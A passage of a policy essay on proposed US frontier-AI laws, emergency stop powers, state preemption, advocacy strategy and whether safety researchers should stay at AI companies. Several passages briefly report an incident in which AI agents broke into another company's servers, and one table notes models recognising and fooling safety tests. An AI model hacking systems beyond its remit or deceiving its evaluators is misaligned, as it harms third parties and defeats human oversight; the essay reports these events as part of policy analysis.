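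This outline is stricter than the leaked draft on evaluators and on who can block a model. The FRONTIER Act already contains versions of the first two principles, and its assessors' continuing access resembles the third, but it has nothing like the last two. The bill would not limit a company's use of AI to speed up its research unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. It would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Testers could use that time to look for flaws before the model writes code or training data for the next one.

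Suppose a company's current model doubles the speed of its research and a new one would triple it. If the company used the new model from the first day, it would do as much research in 180 days as unaided staff would do in 540. A 60-day wait would reduce that to 480 days' worth, and a 90-day wait to 450, which is 17% less than with no wait. The wait would slow the company more if such improvements arrived more often, which is when Amodei most wants companies to slow down.

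A developer could avoid the rule by dividing one large improvement into many small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable", or by describing ordinary research as safety work. Safety work can be hard to separate from other research, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A regulator would need records of which model did which work, and someone inside the company to check them. Casar's ban on AI building AI would remove the argument over waiting times, but Congress would still have to decide how much help from AI to allow, because AI already writes most of the code at leading developers.

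### Defining a ban

Sanders and Casar have already changed their definition of superintelligence. Their 3 September summary included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, they were defining superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The earlier definition might have banned models that people already use. The later one is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with, or how to count domains for a model that might prove theorems better than any mathematician but be bad at running a small shop.

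The definition also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, even if it isn't better than people at most things. That is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test for it directly. Inspectors would have to infer it from narrower tests of hacking, deception or weapons design, and experts would disagree about what the results meant. This is also a legal problem. Researchers could face 20 years in prison for an illegal experiment, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what they forbid.

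Limits on computing power are much clearer. Before a training run begins, a developer can calculate how many operations it will need, and an inspector can check the figure against chips and electricity use. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. At the rates of improvement that Barnett cites, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 between seven months and two years from now.

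The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so more efficient models could fall outside the law as they became more dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, at $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, that sum buys more operations, so larger models fall below the threshold unless Homeland Security changes the definition in its yearly review.

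The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act bases its temporary pause on a threshold number of operations, which the new department would adjust every year, and its permanent ban on what a system can do. A regulator could enforce the pause fairly easily, but the ban would be harder to enforce unless the department turned its definition into specific tests that developers could run during training.

### Should officials need a court's permission?

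The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would both let the government stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would require officials to persuade a court first, while the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

The company then has 10 days to request a hearing before the department, which has 30 days to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The secretary can replace it with a 90-day final order, and can renew that order after making a new finding of danger. Unless the company has a constitutional claim, no court can review the order until it is final. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for more than six weeks before any judge considered the evidence.

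Supporters of this arrangement can point to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents went from starting a message board to running code on another company's servers in three days. But a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The greater difficulty is that the company holds most of the evidence, so the government might not be able to prove an imminent danger until it had investigated.

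The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is an argument for going to court before issuing an emergency order. Judge Lin found that officials had punished the company for its speech, and a politically motivated commerce secretary might use emergency orders in the same way. A secretary could also do too little, because the bill allows emergency orders but never requires one, even when a licensed assessor has reported an imminent catastrophe.

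That discretion would matter more because the FRONTIER Act would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The export-control directive of June 2026 would probably be unlawful if officials based it on such a risk. The act would give companies the predictable procedure Lieu wants, but it would leave one cabinet secretary in control of the main emergency power.

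### State laws and lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act conflicts most directly with the coalition over preemption. States could no longer enforce their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the preemption targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and decide what their own agencies buy.

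This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* makes the same comparison for the earlier draft on which the bill is based. The FRONTIER Act would also give the public some protections that the states gave up, including yearly audits and fines that accumulate daily. A developer that now answers to several states would follow one set of rules.

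Unless Congress changed the bill's timing, however, state rules could disappear before anything replaced them. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would have up to a year after that to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have six months to set up a way to report incidents. A federal minimum would avoid this gap and also let states respond to new dangers while Congress was deadlocked.

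People who suffer harm can also sue companies for damages without waiting for a regulator. The FRONTIER Act keeps state laws that apply to everyone, so they should still be able to sue a developer for ordinary negligence. The developer would probably tell the jury that a licensed assessor had approved its precautions. That would help its defence, but following safety regulations doesn't usually protect a company from liability by itself.

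Assessors would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue one only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If an assessor carelessly approved a model that then destroyed $2 billion of property, the assessor would owe the owners nothing. Without some protection, few firms might take on the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. The bill relies on licences rather than lawsuits to hold assessors accountable. The government must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and recommended a fix.

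Lawsuits can also deal with harms that legislators didn't anticipate, but they come after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. They are therefore better used alongside a power to stop dangerous work than in place of it. Senate Republican leader John Thune has been drafting another bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. According to WLRN, early versions would have made companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms their models cause.

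### Would these laws protect the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics of AI licensing make the same argument about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Fixed compliance costs are one reason to take seriously the concern that these laws would protect incumbents. If complying with the FRONTIER Act cost $10 million a year, that would be about 3% of annual AI spending for a company that had just reached the bill's $1 billion threshold, but 0.3% for a company that spent ten times as much. A pause could protect incumbents more directly. Casar promises that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", so OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while a new competitor could not legally train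 one of similar power.

Companies also help write the rules. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that a frontier developer was offering a full framework just as policymakers in Washington were looking for one. According to Semafor, developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the text of Thune's bill in September, before the public could read it.

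Anthropic's leaked draft strengthens the critics' case. The company publicly asked for strict rules while privately circulating a bill that would have made it harder for the government to stop its work. It kept the draft confidential, so outsiders could not object until Politico published it. Anthropic might answer that a Republican Congress was more likely to pass a modest bill. Amodei's November outline was stronger, but it followed the public criticism, so it doesn't show what the company would have accepted without that pressure.

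Several facts count against the view that these bills are simply regulatory capture. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act place their heaviest duties on the richest developers, and most start-ups would never reach the thresholds. Parts of the industry have also resisted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor could expose trade secrets. The developer with the strongest unreleased model would also lose the most from a 60 to 90 day wait, so self-interest is an unlikely reason for a leading company to propose that rule.

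Whether a rule serves incumbents depends more on its details than on who suggested it. If companies may choose evaluators who need no licence, an audit requirement places little burden on them and gives them something to show the public. The same requirement is much more demanding if the government can revoke an evaluator's licence for approving an unsafe model. Legislators could also publish the comments they receive from companies and advocacy groups, so outsiders could see who asked for each change.

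## Should advocates ask for modest rules or for a ban?

In September 2026, twenty organisations asked the Senate for safety standards and independent testing, while Sanders and Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could support both. But campaigners have limited time and money, and a demand for a ban may make legislators either more or less willing to discuss audits.

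### What modest rules can do

Modest rules make developers disclose, test or report something, but they don't let anyone halt training. The main reason to ask for them is that legislatures pass them, as California and New York did. They also prepare a government to enforce stronger rules. Officials can't limit training unless they know who is training large models and have staff who can judge the test results. A reporting law would help with both, and legislators could tighten it once there is an office to administer it.

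Some modest rules would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than others, and some would be more useful to a later ban.

| Rule | How it could reduce risk | Main weakness | Use to a later ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Slow foreign rivals, which eases the pressure to race | Do nothing about competition between American companies | Keep chips in fewer places |
| Government standards body | Gives companies good practices to copy | Can't make them do so | Could become the regulator |
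| Tests for dangerous abilities | Give officials evidence of danger | Models increasingly recognise tests, and a very capable one could fool them | Supply the danger signs that trigger a halt |
| Published safety frameworks | Let outsiders criticise weak plans | Companies may promise less | Little |
| Notice of large training runs | Does little alone | Officials can't act on the notice | Essential, because inspectors must know where training happens |
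| Whistleblower protection | Brings hidden dangers to light | Depends on someone noticing and speaking up | Helps expose secret training |
| Incident reports | Show politicians what has gone wrong | The first serious incident may come too late | Build support for a ban |
| Security against theft | Stops rivals from copying a model | Strong enough security would no longer be a modest demand | Stops banned models from spreading |

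Most of these rules produce information, so they make people safer only if someone acts on it. Their value therefore depends heavily on whether stronger rules follow.

Modest laws have sometimes led to stricter ones and sometimes held them back. The first federal air pollution law in the United States, in 1955, did little more than pay for research. Fifteen years later Congress set national limits and told carmakers to cut their main emissions by about 90%. By contrast, in 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred states from demanding a stronger one. Tobacco companies later used the label as a defence when smokers sued them, and the Food and Drug Administration gained the power to regulate cigarettes only in 2009.

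Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, which they call the foot-in-the-door effect. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of these experiments and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. Legislatures may behave differently from individuals because their members change and lobbyists try to influence them between votes.

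### The case against starting small

Modest rules can use up political attention. Legislators who have just passed an AI law may feel they have dealt with the subject, and campaigners who worked on it for two years could not use that time to push for anything stronger. How much this matters depends on what a group gives up. When a group that wants a ban published a statement supporting SB 53, it lost perhaps a day's work, and no stronger California bill was competing for the same votes. A group that moved its whole staff to transparency laws would give up much more.

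A weak law can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Westover and Sheffield fear such "safety-washing" even from Amodei's stricter proposals, Common Dreams reports. The cigarette label is a good example of the danger, although the law that required it also barred states from going further, which many modest AI rules would not do. Advocates who accept a small law can reduce this risk by refusing preemption of state laws and asking for a fixed date by which legislators must review the law.

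### An expected-value example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a modest law has a 50% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while a ban has a 5% chance of passing and would cut the risk by 8 points. The choice depends on both how likely each is to pass and how much it would cut the risk.

The expected cut is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points for the modest law and 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points for the ban. Advocates who can ask for only one should choose the modest law unless the ban's chance of passing is above 6.25%.

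Advocates can usually ask for both. Suppose the demand for a ban alarms some legislators and lowers the modest law's chance of passing from 50% to 30%. That reduces the expected cut by 0.2 points, so adding the demand is worthwhile only if it gives the ban more than a 2.5% chance (0.025 × 8 = 0.2). At 5%, asking for both gives an expected cut of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 points, more than asking for either alone.

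The same calculation applies to the worry that a modest law would falsely reassure people and make a ban less likely. If the modest law passes, it cuts risk by 1 point. To cancel that gain, it would have to lower the ban's chance by 12.5 percentage points, which is impossible because that chance is only 5%. But if the modest law cuts risk by only 0.1 points, a fall of 1.25 points in the ban's chance would be enough. People who think modest rules achieve almost nothing therefore have much more reason to worry about false reassurance than people who think the rules help.

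The sum treats each law as a one-off vote, although a modest law passed this year could change the chance of a ban five years later. It also leaves out the medicines and other benefits that a ban would delay or prevent, the possibility that other countries would carry on developing AI, and the options between modest rules and a ban, such as a power to block particular models.

Advocates probably disagree more about how much each law would reduce risk than about its chance of passing. Someone who trusts testing might estimate that the modest law would cut risk by 4 points, in which case the ban would need a 25% chance of passing to match it. This calculation also leaves out the harm from dishonesty. A group that believes only a ban can prevent extinction, but publicly asks for nothing beyond audits, may lose people's trust when they find out what it believes.

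### Does a radical group help or harm moderates?

The 20-point penalty in the example is a guess about the radical flank effect, which is how much a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look extreme.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in the United States that tested this, varying a group's demands separately from its behavior. In the larger experiment, 1,656 people read about a climate group that wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either within a year or over 15 years. Some read that its members held peaceful marches, and others read that they damaged property and threw stones at the cars of oil company employees. Everyone then read the same description of a second,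 moderate group.

Average support for the moderates was 73 out of 100 when the first group used radical tactics, compared with 69 when it was peaceful. Willingness to act for the moderates, for example by signing a petition, rose from 49 to 53. An experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people found a similar increase in support, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both increases in support are small, about one-seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary.

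Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Like radical tactics, they made the radical group itself less popular. If this applies to AI, a peaceful campaign for a ban would have little effect on the popularity of groups that want audits and would mostly hurt its own.

That is some evidence against a large penalty, though it concerns the public rather than legislators. A senator negotiating over an audit bill might use the threat of a ban to win votes, or might decide that audits are the first step towards a ban. Simpson and colleagues also point out that the experiments made contrast easier to find, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. And nobody tried to convince participants that the two groups were really the same, as opponents of a real movement would.

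### Just Stop Oil

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the British group Just Stop Oil. In November 2022 its members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for much of a week. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) compared YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

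The protest probably caused only part of this small rise. For each extra point of awareness, support went up by 0.09 points. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would explain about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time and may have caused some of the rest. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies, and may have become slightly less supportive.

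In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) say the survey evidence supports the flank effect "to a very small extent". They studied newspaper coverage and public opinion over Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign and found that the campaign had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets. It also pushed politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. But newspapers mostly covered the protests as disorder and crime, and courts sent five activists to prison for four to five years each.

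Just Stop Oil used disruptive tactics to press a fairly narrow demand, an end to new fossil fuel licences. When it gave up disruptive protest in March 2025, it said it had won that demand. Most campaigns to stop advanced AI make a sweeping demand and use conventional tactics, so Just Stop Oil's record is a poor guide to how they will fare.

### What extreme protest costs

Even if radicals help moderates a little, they may damage the cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump. Psyciencia gives the total sample as 3,399. People supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. People who already shared the movement's politics reacted in much the same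 way.

In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they tended to believe these tactics would win public support, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Ozden, a co-author of the Just Stop Oil survey study, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the experiments show every participant a protest, whereas in real life few people hear about a quiet one. Berglund and colleagues' figures support his point about attention. In April 2023, small Just Stop Oil protests got more press coverage than a London march at least a hundred times larger.

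Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a recent British trial in which 2,573 people each read one of 100 randomly chosen real news articles about disruptive protests, and 649 read none. Reading an article raised support for three environmental policies by 3%, from 47%, but reduced the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5%, from 54%. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protest damaged opinions of the activists but not support for climate action.

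These results conflict with those of Feinberg and colleagues on whether the cause suffers, but all of them suggest that disruptive activists make themselves less popular. The benefit to moderates is less reliable. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found this benefit in a British experiment with 485 people but not in an American one with 455, where radical tactics only reduced support for the radicals. Violence seems to be the main exception to the encouraging results. According to a review cited in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, harm to moderates is more likely once violence is involved.

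### The AI campaign groups

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the flank experiments with AI groups. The climate findings are easier to apply if we separate each AI group's demands from its tactics.

| Group | What it asks for | How it campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies | Mandatory safety standards and independent evaluation | Letters, lobbying and work on bills |
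| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, and binding rules for other powerful AI | Briefings for legislators, and messages from their constituents |
| MIRI | An international halt to work towards superintelligence | Books, research and policy advice |
| PauseAI | An international pause until developers can show that powerful AI is safe | Volunteer groups, lobbying and lawful protests |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds humans | Blockades and other civil disobedience |

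Only Stop AI uses the kind of tactics that produced a flank effect in the experiments. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025 and police arrested three of them, according to a guide on Longterm Wiki. One of its founders later joined a hunger strike outside AI companies. But a radical group can't make moderates look reasonable to people who have never heard of it, and Stop AI is far less well known than Just Stop Oil. After the M25 protests, 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil.

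In late 2025, reports linked Stop AI to alleged violent threats against OpenAI employees. The group says it is committed to non-violence. An attack by anyone connected with the movement could harm groups that had nothing to do with it, so moderates have a practical reason as well as a moral one to condemn threats quickly.

ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI make radical demands by ordinary means, and they show that advocates can demand a ban without opposing modest rules. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That request is milder than the group's proposed ban on superintelligence, and ControlAI could make it without hiding the larger aim. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, has also backed smaller steps such as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. This may confuse a few listeners, but most can understand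 that a group seeking a halt would also accept less. It is still unknown whether demanding a ban makes modest rules harder to pass.

PauseAI says it is building what lobbyists lack, a public that will reward politicians for acting. The group reports in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a member of the European Parliament agreed with it but said she could not act without public support. PauseAI had spent about $600,000 since 2023 and was active in more than 15 countries. Public First spent over a hundred times as much in 2026 alone. A group as small as PauseAI can test messages and train organisers, but its failure to win a pause so far is weak evidence of what a well-funded campaign could do.

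*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that protests work by getting people who already agree to say so, which leads others to do the same, and that PauseAI is protesting too early. A rally of thirty people may persuade onlookers that hardly anyone cares. PauseAI might reply that larger movements also began with small rallies.

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement needs a simple demand that lasts for years, but the right AI policy changes quickly. More members would not solve this problem. He points out that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10^25 operations, would now have an unworkable demand. Campaigners could partly avoid this by demanding a regulator with the power to stop training and letting it set the limit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act partly takes this approach.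 But "give a regulator adjustable powers" is a much weaker slogan than "pause AI".

### Jobs, children and surveillance

People in the polls worried more about jobs than about extinction, and tests of advocacy messages had similar results. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages on six themes were most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports on a British trial of 3,467 adults, run by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026. Extinction was also the least motivating of the harms tested there, scoring 14 out of 100.

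Neither result means that campaigners should stop mentioning extinction, because both studies compared harms with each other, and a harm that came last could still move some people. Moving people to act on jobs may also do nothing to bring about limits on training. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not as a reason for political action.

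The Hugging Face incident may have made catastrophic risk easier to explain. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals, in which participants rated a message as they listened. In the first round, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in, which most participants had never heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and horrified many people. This result is promising but tentative, because the groups were small and other parts of the script also changed.

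Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and privacy, then telling the Hugging Face story, then explaining future dangers and finally proposing specific rules. Participants liked all six proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The rules included government testing, incident reports, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips, but no pause or ban. A broad coalition could therefore win modest rules without convincing anyone that AI could cause extinction, but it would probably have to convince people of that to win a ban.

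Older advice on coalitions has the same limit. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe were wasting effort fighting each other. They listed policies that both groups could support, all of them modest, including independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, more expert staff in government and clear liability for developers. The coalition's letter to the Senate has a similar list, which suggests that their advice was sound.

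Allies are harder to keep when they want different laws. A union may want a say in how employers use AI, and a pause on training would not stop employers from replacing workers with existing models. Parents' groups may want age limits on chatbots. Congress could grant both demands without limiting frontier training, and these allies might then stop campaigning. Civil liberties groups could help campaigners oppose military exemptions, but some would dislike the chip tracking and intrusive inspections that a ban needs.

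Broad coalitions still help on the whole, according to the best evidence from AI disputes. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which workers, residents or campaigners challenged an AI system or the people behind it. The factors that shaped the outcome included coalitions, publicity, and harm that people could see and trace to someone. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so their study can't show how often such campaigns succeed. They also found that victories were often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure while institutions carry out their promises.

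A coalition can avoid some of the blurring of its members' demands if they agree on one bill and keep their other demands separate. Incident reporting suits this well, because a parent, a union and a group that fears extinction can all use the same reports. A group that wants a ban can join that campaign and keep arguing for the ban under its own name. But if it let the coalition's list of demands replace its own, legislators could pass everything on the list and believe they had given the group what it wanted.

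## Should people who want limits work inside the companies?

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he studies how to make AI models do what people intend. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He still works at Anthropic, though he says it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. His colleague Jacob Coxon shared his fears and resigned because of them in September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

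Many people who want limits on AI must decide whether to stay at the companies developing it. If they stay, they may make dangerous work safer, but they may also help their company go faster.

### The case for staying

Safety researchers need access to the strongest models because some dangerous behaviour appears only in them, and companies often have stronger models than they have released. Employees can also change how a company trains a model, which outsiders can't do.

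Insiders sometimes affect decisions. Anthropic's safety staff delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost a week in 2025, and objections from OpenAI employees led Greg Brockman to withdraw a $25 million political donation. But OpenAI continued the tests in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, even though it had safety staff and monitoring tools.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton, who left the team in August, describes a dilemma for employees who think of quitting. If they quit, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm.

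Scott Alexander made a similar argument about whole companies in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. People who worried about AI safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander thought that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt these three most, because they cared enough to feel ashamed. If they slowed down or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and admitted that a choice between 2030 and 2060 might look very different, since thirty more years could transform alignment research.

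He also feared that open hostility would cost safety researchers their funding, their access to new models and the goodwill of other AI researchers.

Some of this argument is weaker now. Alexander hoped that a careful company with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace, but OpenAI and Anthropic are now racing each other for the lead. The Pacing the Frontier letter showed that years of public calls for a pause had not turned AI researchers against safety. Some outsiders, such as METR's evaluators at Anthropic, now have close access to the companies. So a researcher who wants to fix models still gains a lot from working at a developer, but one who wants to measure the danger gains less than in 2022.

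Benton left Anthropic to join METR. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how far it has advanced.

Alexander's point about shame has held up better. Anthropic and OpenAI respond to criticism from safety advocates much more than Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does.

### Why Coxon and Robinson left

According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Coxon left the AI industry altogether after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he announced his resignation on 9 September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not really grasped what was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they thought no rival would be as careful.

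He later told Time magazine that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Coxon thought this kind of accommodation from inside the companies was fatalism.

David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon's announcement. During his three and a half years there, he helped write its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to the company's habit of releasing a system and then strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He thinks more capable models need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*,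 2026). He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup stop a single human error from causing a disaster.

Robinson felt he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight for a different safety culture and new research, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He was not asking for new laws. His experience is evidence against the idea that a senior insider can reform a company, though others may have had more success.

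OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. For example, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week. But Robinson's complaint was about how carefully the company works the rest of the time.

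The closest Anthropic came to answering Coxon was Amodei's September essay, published three days later. Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had sought a middle way.

### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

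Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China. He also rejects each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely. But he does not condemn people who stay at the companies, and he concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it needed people like them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. His argument may still be right, but he was comparing the companies with an alternative that he runs. He doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, so he was not asking people to leave the companies to campaign for laws.

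### Do shares bias judgement?

Staff at a leading developer can now lose a great deal of money if the company slows down. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each of the seven co-founders has more than $20 billion. The other employees have at most about $17 million each on average if the estimate includes the co-founders, and about $44 million if it doesn't. Even at $17 million, a safety delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost the average employee about $870,000.

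Employees could also help weaken one of the company's safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

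But wealth does not seem to make staff deny the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says that more senior employees are more worried, and senior employees usually hold more shares. If money affects their judgement, it probably makes the arguments for carrying on seem stronger. Love of the work can do the same. Bengio writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his research might do harm.

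Shares can also make it easier to leave, because a rich employee doesn't need the next pay cheque. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so critics can hardly say he hopes to profit from the company he criticised.

### The counterfactual test

An employee who does good work can't take credit for all of it, because someone else would have done part of it. The counterfactual test therefore compares what happens if a person holds a job with what would happen if they didn't:

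effect of staying = (your safety work − your replacement's) − harm from the extra speed you give the company − harm from the extra standing you give it.

A respected safety team improves a company's standing by reassuring customers, recruits and legislators that the company has the danger under control. An employee's effect on the company's speed and standing also depends on what a replacement would contribute. If a replacement would write the same code, for example, the employee doesn't speed up the company's work.

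A positive result isn't enough to justify staying, since the person might do more good elsewhere. In the example below, a safety researcher could do work worth 3 points a year at an outside evaluator. All the numbers are invented, and a point stands for a fixed reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

| | Trusts the company | Has mixed views | Distrusts the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her safety work | 10 | 10 | 10 |
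| A replacement's safety work | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Harm from extra speed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harm from extra standing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of staying | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Value of her work outside | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Better choice | Stay | Leave | Leave |

The columns describe the same researcher, with the same skills and job offer, and differ only in her guesses about the company and her replacement. With mixed views, she does some good by staying but would do more by leaving.

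The size of the danger has little effect on the choice. If AI were twice as dangerous, every number in the table might roughly double, and the better choice would stay the same. This helps explain how Hubinger and Coxon can agree about the danger and still choose differently. Another difference is that Hubinger works on alignment while Coxon worked on training models, so Coxon may have had less safety work to give up and more reason to worry about speed.

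People can easily use the test to justify what they already want to do. Someone who wants to stay may assume that a replacement would speed up the company just as much but do far less for safety. Both assumptions can be true, since a careless engineer may work as fast as a careful one, but they also both support the choice that person already prefers.

The test also applies to only one person at a time. A company can replace one researcher within months, but it would struggle to replace several hundred who left together. Bengio was writing to all of them, and if many took his advice, the effect could be much larger than the sum of the effects each would expect from leaving alone. Their departure could also leave the people who worry least in charge of the company.

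### Did the resignations change anything?

A public resignation can draw attention to a danger, an effect the table leaves out. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* credits Coxon's departure with helping to bring fear of AI into the mainstream. Amodei called for a slowdown three days after Coxon left.

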